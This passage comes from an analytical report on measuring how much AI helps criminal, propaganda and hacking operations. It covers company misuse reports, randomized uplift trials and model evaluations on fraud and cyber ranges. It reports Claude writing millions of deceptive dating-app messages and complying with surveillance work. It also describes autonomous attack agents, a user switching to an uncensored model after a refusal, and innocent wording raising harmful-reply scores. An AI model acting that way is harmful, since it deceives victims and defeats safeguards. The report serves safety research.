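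Detection also depends on who is already looking. Anthropic began investigating the radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and OpenAI began one of its investigations into propaganda in Africa after a lead from Meta. Operations in places or languages that few investigators monitor are probably less likely to appear in reports.

Early detection also affects the recorded harm. Anthropic stopped several influence operations before they could build an audience. Their small reach is partly a result of the bans, so it is weak evidence of what they would have achieved if nobody had intervened.

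### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges uplift by how much AI adds to an operation's speed, scale and depth. Analysts assess these by judgement, without a formula or a common unit. Speed is the easiest to observe. In one ShinyHunters case, the criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale covers the number of victims or the volume of work. Depth is less clearly defined, but Anthropic describes attackers reaching further into systems and using knowledge they lack themselves.

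The network of fake dating apps is a good test of the measure because Anthropic counted its messages. Claude wrote about 2.36 million in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If one worker could write 1,000 messages a day, Claude did the work of about 170 people. The estimate depends heavily on that rate, and would be about 340 people at 500 messages a day or about 85 at 2,000.

Even a correct figure for labour would not show how much uplift AI provided. If the studio would otherwise have hired 170 people, AI saved it their wages and added no messages. If it could have afforded only 20, it would have sent 20,000 messages a day, and AI multiplied its output by more than eight. Anthropic suggests a reason to expect the second effect, which is that when AI makes a campaign cheaper and the potential revenue stays the same, more targets become worth pursuing. A lonely user who spends very little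 may not justify a worker's time but can still be profitable when a program sends the messages.

Anthropic does not report the victims' losses, and the number of messages doesn't show how large they were. The same 2.36 million messages could have brought in $25,000, if 2% of the 25,000 known users spent $50 each, or $1 million, if 20% spent $200 each.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

For propaganda, Anthropic and OpenAI both use a scale of six categories from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The table shows how the two companies rated the operations in three of their 2026 reports:

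| Category | How far the operation spreads | Anthropic's ratings | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Pro-government posts in Kenya | Chinese campaigns about American data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | French advertising agency; Malaysian election platform; Iranian opposition group | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state propaganda bodies; fake news in Bangladesh; UAE operation | Posts for the Russian network Rybar (top of the category) |
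| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | Radio station in the Central African Republic | Campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina; articles on African politics, probably from Russia (both at the low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | – | – |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | – | – |

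Anthropic did not rate a group of Russian state media workers who used Claude for editorial work, and OpenAI did not rate the Chinese "cyber special operations".

The categories rank content by the kinds of places it reaches, not by how many people read it. The campaign in Argentina ran Facebook pages that typically had a few hundred followers, but it got a 4 because regional news sites published some of its articles. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but the operation got a 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 after finding matching videos on several platforms, although it had no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

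Nimmo based the scale on evidence that outside researchers can observe and check as soon as a post appears, because they usually have no reliable information about an operation's goals. This makes the scale practical for comparing operations quickly. But *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations meant to go viral and works less well when wide exposure is not the aim.

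In the UAE operation, for example, the operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and also used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. A speech to that audience could matter even if hardly anyone saw it online. Anthropic's account is unclear about whether the testimony was delivered. Its list of trends describes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its case study says the company cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

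SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that a rigorous assessment of digital influence has to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation, and that platform figures are useful only when they help to estimate that difference. Measuring AI's uplift requires a second comparison, with the same campaign run without AI. Suppose a radio campaign that used AI changed 1,000 people's votes, and the same campaign with human writers would have changed 950. The campaign's effect is 1,000 votes, but AI's uplift is only 50. A Breakout rating measures neither, and would probably be the same with or without AI.

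### Why some propaganda found an audience

Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. Content reached the most real people when state media distributed it by radio or television. The unrated Russian media workers had the advantage of an existing outlet. Claude let one employee produce far more than they could have alone, and in at least one case its text was broadcast. However, a Telegram post from the same group of cases had only about 2,000 views, so access to state media did not guarantee every item a large audience.

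OpenAI found a small natural experiment in the Rybar case. One prompt to ChatGPT produced seven tweets, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

The difference in follower counts is a reasonable explanation for most of the gap in views, but not all of it. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers, but its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views. The tweets were also worded differently. More importantly, AI wrote all six, so the comparison shows that AI text can do very well or very badly, but not whether human writers would have done better.

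The main obstacle for these operations seems to be getting an audience. AI can still help a group that already has one fill its airtime more cheaply or in more languages.

### Do attackers still need skill?

One of Anthropic's main conclusions about hacking is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic infers this from what attackers achieved. A lone hacktivist, scattered criminals and a Russian espionage group all ran campaigns against many victims, and Anthropic judges that each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

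Talos reached a different conclusion in 2026, finding that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI can do for them. It collected many of the records that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex leave on the computers that run them, including logs of the user's prompts. It then assessed the skill of the people behind these records and looked at what they had built.

At the lower end, a person with little understanding of programming used AI to build a tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic. They already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. But they could not repair the tool without AI, and by then the model had started to object. A junior-to-intermediate security tester used AI to try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked.

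Another actor knew a great deal about bulk email but much less about programming. AI built and ran a system that could handle tens of millions of contact records. Throughout the period Talos could see, the system failed to authenticate its messages properly, and Gmail eventually began to restrict them. Much of the AI's work was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

The most capable operators built a framework called Hephaestus, which divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised AI agents. It could carry out an attack without human involvement, from initial research to lasting access, and it succeeded against several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

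The two findings are easier to reconcile once the stages of a campaign come into view. Suppose an attack has five necessary stages. A novice has a 10% chance at each, while an expert has a 90% chance at four and a 10% chance at the fifth. Now suppose AI raises every stage that was below 50% to exactly 50%:

| Attacker | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
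|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.001% | 3.1% | 3,125 | 3 |
| Expert with one weak stage | 6.6% | 33% | 5 | 26 |

The novice's chance of success rises by a far larger factor, so attacks that used to require an expert now occasionally succeed without one, which fits Anthropic's headline. But the expert gains far more successful attacks, which fits Talos's finding. Like this expert, the bulk mailer had relevant knowledge, in this case of email, and AI supplied the programming.

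Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that AI has "leveled the playing field" between criminal groups and states, which does conflict with Talos's account. In the example, the gap between novice and expert widens from about 7 successes per 100 attempts to about 30.

Neither Anthropic nor Talos measured skill independently. Anthropic had limited evidence that the attackers in its report were unskilled. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool, and two members of a Chinese espionage group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Talos judged skill partly from the same records that showed how well each project went. An actor whose project fails tends to look like a novice, which could create some of the link between skill and results. The link is still plausible, because the records also contain direct signs of inexperience, such as users asking how to run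 code AI had just written for them.

### When each company sees only part of a campaign

Suppose two companies' models each help with two stages of a fraud and raise the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 60%. Each company sees an uplift of 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, across its two stages. The uplift for the whole fraud is 1.44 × 1.44, or about 2.1, but neither company can calculate it alone.

The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories and 1,500 image descriptions. Claude did not make images, so Anthropic thinks the descriptions probably went to other companies' models. Anthropic could count the text but could not follow the complete videos from production to audience.

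Counting campaigns is also difficult. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's service. Without such contact, two companies could report the same campaign as two separate ones. Stolen access keys also make counting harder, because an attacker's activity appears under the names of legitimate customers.

Models that run on an actor's own computers are even harder to observe. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic could see much of the design work, but the finished platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the intelligence service uses it.

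Talos can sometimes see how an actor used several providers' models because it works from files on the actors' machines. In one case it watched a user give up on a model that refused and turn to an uncensored one, which did the work. The company whose model refused might have recorded a success for its safeguards. But Talos sees only people who leave such files behind, and for one major case it had instructions and output but no conversation.

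### Companies' interests

AI companies choose which cases of misuse to publish, and they have a stake in how readers interpret them. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and a related network that spread false claims about ChatGPT. The activity was in the lowest Breakout category, and OpenAI says its importance does not lie in any shift in public opinion. The activity may still be worth exposing, but OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an obvious interest in showing that some criticism of them is foreign propaganda.

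Anthropic devotes a long part of its report to Chinese companies that used Claude's answers to train competing models. It argues that the copies lack Claude's safeguards, which is a safety concern, but the copying also threatens its business. Talos advises organisations to explore AI agents for defence, and its parent company, Cisco, sells security products.

These interests give more reason to doubt how companies choose cases than to doubt the facts they report. Companies also publish facts that embarrass them, as when Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Such admissions deserve more trust than claims that a company's newest safeguards worked. Outside evidence can also support a company's account. In a 2023 investigation, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had already described a surveillance product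 very similar to one that Anthropic later found a customer building.

### A shared record of attacks

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a 2026 study for RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recommend that threat intelligence teams and AI developers together build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. They also recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide.

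Companies already exchange web addresses, account names and other signs of an attacker. This helps them block the attacker, but measuring uplift would require different records, such as the stages where AI helped, the attempts that failed, the hours of human work and the victims' losses. A common record could also show when two companies were describing the same campaign. But the proposed database covers cyber activity, so it could miss the fraud or propaganda that follows a break-in.

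The database would also have to include attacks in which investigators looked for AI and found none, so that there is something to compare the AI cases with. Even then, the comparison could mislead. Suppose skilled attackers succeed 40% of the time and unskilled ones 10%, whether or not they use AI. If two-thirds of the attackers who use AI are skilled, but only one-third of the others are, the database will show a 30% success rate with AI and 20% without it. AI would appear to raise the success rate by half, although the difference is due entirely to the attackers' skill.

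Recording each attacker's skill would reduce this error if investigators could judge skill without looking at the result. An experiment can avoid the error by assigning AI at random, so that skilled people are no more likely to receive it than anyone else.

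## Controlled trials with human participants

An uplift trial assigns AI access at random, so if the group with AI does much better, AI is the likely reason. Researchers call a difference *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, where "rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time.

The control group works with ordinary tools. In the biology trial described below, its members could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but filters blocked AI services, email and chat. The AI developer Reflection instead compared two AI models, to find out whether releasing its Beam model would add to the risk from Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one model or the other to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The Beam group scored lower. No group worked without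 AI, so the trial does not measure how much either model helped, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Researchers call the harmless substitutes for dangerous work *proxy tasks*. To check whether a proxy is a good one, Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as the expertise, time and materials it takes. They would trust a proxy only if results on it explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, which still leaves up to three-quarters unexplained. For the most dangerous crimes, researchers can check a proxy only against other safe tasks, so they must still judge how well results on the closest safe task apply to the real crime.

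A trial can score each stage, the whole sequence or both. Stage scores and whole-sequence scores diverged in two trials published in 2026.

### RAND's cyber trial

RAND ran its trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants three attack chains, with challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots and had eight hours, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). That later paper found that AI agents could solve the same challenges in under an hour each.

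Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Most of the estimated gains across chains and skill levels were not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would be large if it were real, but the trial was too small to show whether it was. If a quarter of novices would finish the easiest chain without AI, a trial would need about 105 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 43%. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each group, counting novices and technical participants together. Detecting a 5-point rise from the same starting rate would take about 1,250 per group. Confirming that novices gain more than technical people would take nearly 400 people in each of four groups if both started at 25%. On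 the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, so completion rates could show uplift only if AI was good enough to take people all the way to the end.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, which would help across all the tasks. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This makes sense, because a beginner may not know which tool to open or what its output means, and a chatbot can explain both. Later steps depend more on what the participant has found in a particular system, and a chatbot can use only the findings the user shares. Also, if few people got past the early questions, the trial had little data on the later ones, so gains there would be harder to detect.

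Onboarding could matter a lot outside a trial, even if it helped no one finish within eight hours, because more people might attempt an attack and those who failed might try again the next day. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures cover only the people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would raise the AI group's average and make AI look less useful than it was.

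Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and someone using a model without safeguards might have gained more. But in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of biology tasks done on a computer, the vast majority of participants with AI did not report difficulty getting around refusals.

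### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a Massachusetts laboratory, with 39 sessions of four hours each. It used models without safety classifiers so that these would not affect the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to work with AI and the internet (77 participants) or the internet alone (76).

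The five tasks together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody used the product of one task in a later one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

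| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Keeping human cells alive over several generations (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

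The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the core set, the main outcome. None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest to significance, and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at the cell task with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only moderate evidence.

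The core result depends on nine people, four with AI and five without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

The participants' results also departed from the simple product rule. If success at one task had nothing to do with success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both. In the control group, 9 people produced the virus, and 5 of them also assembled the DNA. In the AI group, 14 produced the virus, and 4 of them also assembled the DNA. The same able people tended to succeed at both tasks, especially in the control group. AI seems to have helped more people produce the virus without helping them assemble the DNA, but with so few people, chance could also explain the pattern.

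Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who gets far into a task is counted again at every step along the way, so the 21 results are not independent. As in RAND's trial, AI was good at getting people started. For the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice could not easily recognise these errors.

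Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment can help a model diagnose the problem. But people who used AI more did not do clearly better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. AI users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models helped them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

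The novices in the study of computer-based tasks did worse than the AI alone on many of the tests, even with their fourfold gain in accuracy. When a task happens entirely on a computer, an actor may do best by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed than did. They planned for core success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose a sample large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) had expected 12% and 27%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

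The chance of detecting a real effect is called the trial's *power*. To get 80% power with a 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ is the success rate without AI and $p_2$ the rate with it. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The difference between the rates appears squared at the bottom, so halving it makes the required sample about four times as large.

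For the invented investment fraud, with and without the strict banks, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| What the trial measures | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single stage | 50% | 60% | 385 |
| The whole fraud, with AI helping at every stage | 3.1% | 7.8% | 370 |
| The whole fraud, with payment fixed at 2% | 0.13% | 0.26% | 17,000 |

When AI helps at every stage, the whole fraud is no harder to study than a single stage, because success is rarer but the gains multiply, and the two effects roughly cancel out. With the bottleneck, AI still helps just as much at the other four stages, but hardly anyone reaches the end. A trial with 385 people per group would average about half a success without AI and one with it. It would most likely find no significant difference, even though it would have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at any one of those four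 stages if it tested that stage separately.

A null result for the whole campaign can therefore hide real gains at several stages, which would start to matter if the bottleneck eased.

Small trials are even less informative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier eight-participant laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. If such a trial had four people in each group and scored them as passing or failing, the result would be statistically significant only if everyone with AI passed and everyone without it failed, or the reverse.

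Measuring stages within a full run is difficult because participants drop out along the way. If half the control group drops out at each stage, only about 24 people out of 385 reach the fifth. In the AI group about 50 do, and they may be less skilled on average, since AI helped some of them get that far. Comparing the two remaining groups could make AI look useless or even harmful at that stage. Researchers can avoid this by starting everyone afresh at each stage with the same prepared material, but they then miss the mistakes people would have brought from earlier stages.

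Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. For the fraud without the bottleneck, this raises the requirement from 370 to about 610 people per group. They also suggest designing trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. About 135 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 3.1% to 15.6% with 95% power. But a trial of that size would miss the 2.5-fold rise in the fraud example more than half the time, so whether a trial is large enough depends on which effects its designers are willing to miss.

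When a trial finds no significant difference, they recommend an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The biology trial is more useful by this standard. Its 95% confidence interval for the core set runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, so the data are compatible with AI halving or doubling the rate, but not with a fivefold gain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The biology trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a fivefold uplift, but it offers little reassurance about later models or about experts.

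### Trials in fraud and persuasion

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, followed participants through two stages, building trust and then making a request. For seven days, 22 people each texted with two strangers, one a human and the other an AI agent posing as a human. Both used tactics adapted from scammers' manuals to build trust, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

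The gap is large, but the sample is tiny. Each participant dealt with both partners, and on an exact paired test, ten against four is significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity tool. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers can have months of practice. The researchers also told participants to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which removed the stage at which most real targets would stop replying.

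The trial compared AI alone with people alone, so it measured whether AI could replace a scammer rather than how much it helps one. All 34 scam insiders whom the researchers interviewed about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. To measure how much AI helps scammers, the trial would also have needed a group of human partners who used AI.

Samples can be much larger when the whole task fits into one online session. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on the topics of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had only the hidden goal, and a control group read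 information cards that also favoured one side. The researchers measured whether people changed their beliefs, then whether they would commit to an action in principle, and finally whether they would commit money.

This is closer to a campaign than an opinion survey is, because people can change their minds without being willing to spend money on their new view. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but its effects varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people, so an assessor cannot estimate success by counting those tactics in a transcript. Because the control group read cards instead of talking to a human persuader, the studies do not show what AI would add for a propagandist who already has staff to hold such conversations.

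Two recent phishing studies measured how convincing messages seemed, but not how many people would really click or what an attacker would gain if they did. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people who knew the messages were simulated whether they would open a link, and varied the amount of workplace detail in each message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate AI-written messages and real phishing emails rather than sending deceptive messages to unsuspecting targets, which would raise serious ethical concerns.

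### Designing a trial of a cross-domain campaign

None of these trials links a break-in to propaganda or fraud. A trial that did might use a fictional political party. A team would break into the party's simulated network, take planted emails, write misleading articles about them and then try to persuade volunteers to donate some of their participation payment to the party's rival. The volunteers would agree beforehand to some deception, and the researchers would tell them the truth afterwards and return the money. Such deception requires safeguards like those in the romance-scam study, whose researchers screened participants for distress, barred links and images from the chats, reviewed the conversations twice a day and let people delete their data at the end.

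The participants would have to be teams with specialised roles. In the scam compounds that the romance-scam study describes, low-level workers find targets and build trust, then pass the victims to senior colleagues who take the money. A trial of individuals would not test this handover, where AI might help by summarising months of conversation or might harm the scheme by passing on a false detail. The trial would also benefit from adding two conditions to Vaccaro and colleagues' three (people alone, AI alone and the two together), with some teams given AI only for hacking and others only for writing. If AI at both stages added more than expected from the two separate gains, the tools would be helping with the connection between the stages.

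Trials of teams are expensive because they need many participants. If the researchers assign whole teams at random, each team counts as one result, however many people it has. With the fraud example's success rates and no severe bottleneck, a simple comparison needs 370 teams in each group, or 3,700 people across both groups if each team has five members. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, a senior author of the biology trial puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the campaign trial would cost about $46 million, though the true cost would probably be lower because most of the biology trial's costs did not depend on the number of participants. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, and expects trials with expert teams to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel work is difficult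 to define.

Such a trial would also take weeks, because people have to learn to use the models and work with each other, and a victim's trust takes time to build. Models improve in the meantime, and developers launched four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. METR suggests running trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, to check the cheaper tests that companies run for each release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting uplift for new models. That could work for small improvements, but a formula based on people using chatbots may fail when agents do most of the work.

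A cheaper design would put most participants at the stages most likely to limit the campaign, as RAND recommends for cyber trials. In the fraud with strict banks, detecting a rise in the payment stage's success rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 people per group if everyone started at that stage. A few dozen teams could then attempt the whole campaign. This would be far too few teams to measure the overall success rate, but enough to reveal common mistakes in the handovers between stages, such as a writer basing an article on an email that the hacking team had misread.

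## Tests of AI models and agents on multi-stage tasks

Testing a model on its own costs far less than recruiting people to work with it, and researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. They still have to choose tasks that matter to a whole campaign. In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a way to choose them in the attack-chain framework that SaferAI later drew on.

### Aiming tests at the costliest phases

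*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes seven typical attack chains, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across over 20 countries and on records of major incidents. The chains include phishing, malware, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, and the interception of communications.

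The researchers then looked for each chain's bottlenecks, which they define mainly by how much time, effort and knowledge a phase takes. They studied timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each phase of past attacks was relative to the others. To test AI on the demanding phases, they used 50 unpublished hacking challenges from an outside company. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: 6 of the 10 easiest, 4 of the 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI was mostly increasing attackers' speed and scale. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected phases where AI showed promise, such as surveying a target, avoiding detection and keeping access.

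Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, which they compare to measuring inflation by the price of a basket of typical goods. A price index can mislead when shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper, and attackers can switch too. Suppose a phishing attack costs $1,000, an attack through a software flaw costs $5,000, and criminals use phishing nine times out of ten. The average attack costs $1,400. If AI cuts the cost of the software route to $500, the basket's average cost falls by about a third, to $950. But if all the criminals switch to the software route, they will pay $500 per attack, a fall of nearly two-thirds. The researchers plan to keep updating the basket, but this would correct the error only after attackers had changed their habits.

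Assessors who look for bottlenecks by how much effort each stage takes can also miss a stage that is easy to attempt but usually fails. In the invented investment fraud, asking a victim to make a payment takes almost no work, yet strict banks stop 98% of the payments. The DeepMind researchers say tests should measure success rates, among other things, but this would reveal the bottleneck only if the assessor chose to test the payment stage.

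### Scoring a fraud one reply at a time

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of scams in February 2026. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, looked at romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages:

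- planning and preparation
- gathering information about targets
- creating false identities, websites or documents
- contacting and deceiving the target
- avoiding detection
- scaling up to reach more people

The researchers wrote two prompts for each stage, an opening request and a follow-up, so each sequence had 12. Specialists from law enforcement and government checked the scenarios. The study tested 14 models under various settings, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded each reply on two scales from 1 to 6. On the scale for usable material, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs more work, 4 is material ready for immediate use, and 5 and 6 are for working tools.

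Across all the models, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained no usable material. Replies that scored 4 or higher contained material that was ready to use. These made up 5.6% of replies across all the models and 22.5% of replies from two models that had been stripped of their safeguards. Wording the requests innocently raised the average score by 0.86 points.

These scores measure a model's willingness to help at least as much as its ability. An altered version of Llama 3.1, a small and fairly old model, had the highest estimated score for usable material, and larger or newer models did not clearly tend to score higher. The study did not include a leading model with its safeguards removed, so the strongest models' low scores show that their safeguards worked against simple requests, but not how much those models could help someone who got past the safeguards.

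According to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the few useful replies came almost entirely from downloadable models with weakened or removed safeguards. But the two altered models were only 2 of about 30 model settings, so if every setting received the same number of prompts, they produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use replies. Weak safeguards on ordinary models may therefore matter more than the contrast between 5.6% and 22.5% suggests.

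The second scale compared each reply with what a web search would provide, and 67.5% of replies were no better than basic search results. Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find, and nobody ran the searches. Without a measured baseline, the study can't show how much uplift the models gave.

The test also did not carry out a complete fraud. The researchers fixed all 12 prompts in advance, so no stage used the model's output from an earlier one, and no victim saw a message. The average also does not show how the useful replies were spread across the stages. If 22.5% of replies are ready to use, and a sequence counts as complete when it has at least one such reply at each of the six stages, the share of complete sequences could be anything from zero to 45%. It would be zero if the model always failed at the same stage, and 45% if every useful reply belonged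 to a complete sequence with exactly one useful reply at each stage.

A criminal may not need a model to complete the whole sequence. Someone who already has a list of victims needs no help finding them, and someone who meets a refusal can write the message personally or ask again. Mai and colleagues describe a model that refused a request in one run because it noticed a pattern of malicious questions, but supplied technical details in another. An average over many runs will therefore understate what a persistent user can get. However, a message that a grader considers ready to use may not deceive anyone.

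The study also tested models only as advisers, whereas Claude deceived users directly in the dating-app operation. Testing whether a model will advise a scammer provides little evidence of how well it could carry out the scam itself.

### Counting steps on a simulated network

On a cyber range, an agent has to use what it has already found and gained. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network and takes 32 steps, from the first survey to a full takeover. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has 7 steps. The researchers counted the steps each agent completed and varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it could use, because more tokens allow more computing.

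With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress (a log-linear relationship), with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can get this improvement by paying for more tokens, without knowing anything more about hacking.

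Counting steps gives partial credit, so it can show progress long before any model completes an attack, but the steps are not equally hard. The best run covered 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only about 43% of the attack when measured by time. By that estimate, the expert would average about 48 minutes on each of the 10 remaining steps, compared with 16 minutes on each completed step. These times are uncertain, since the Institute later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.

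In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, so the seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18, little more than half of the total. The model did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on sections involving ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

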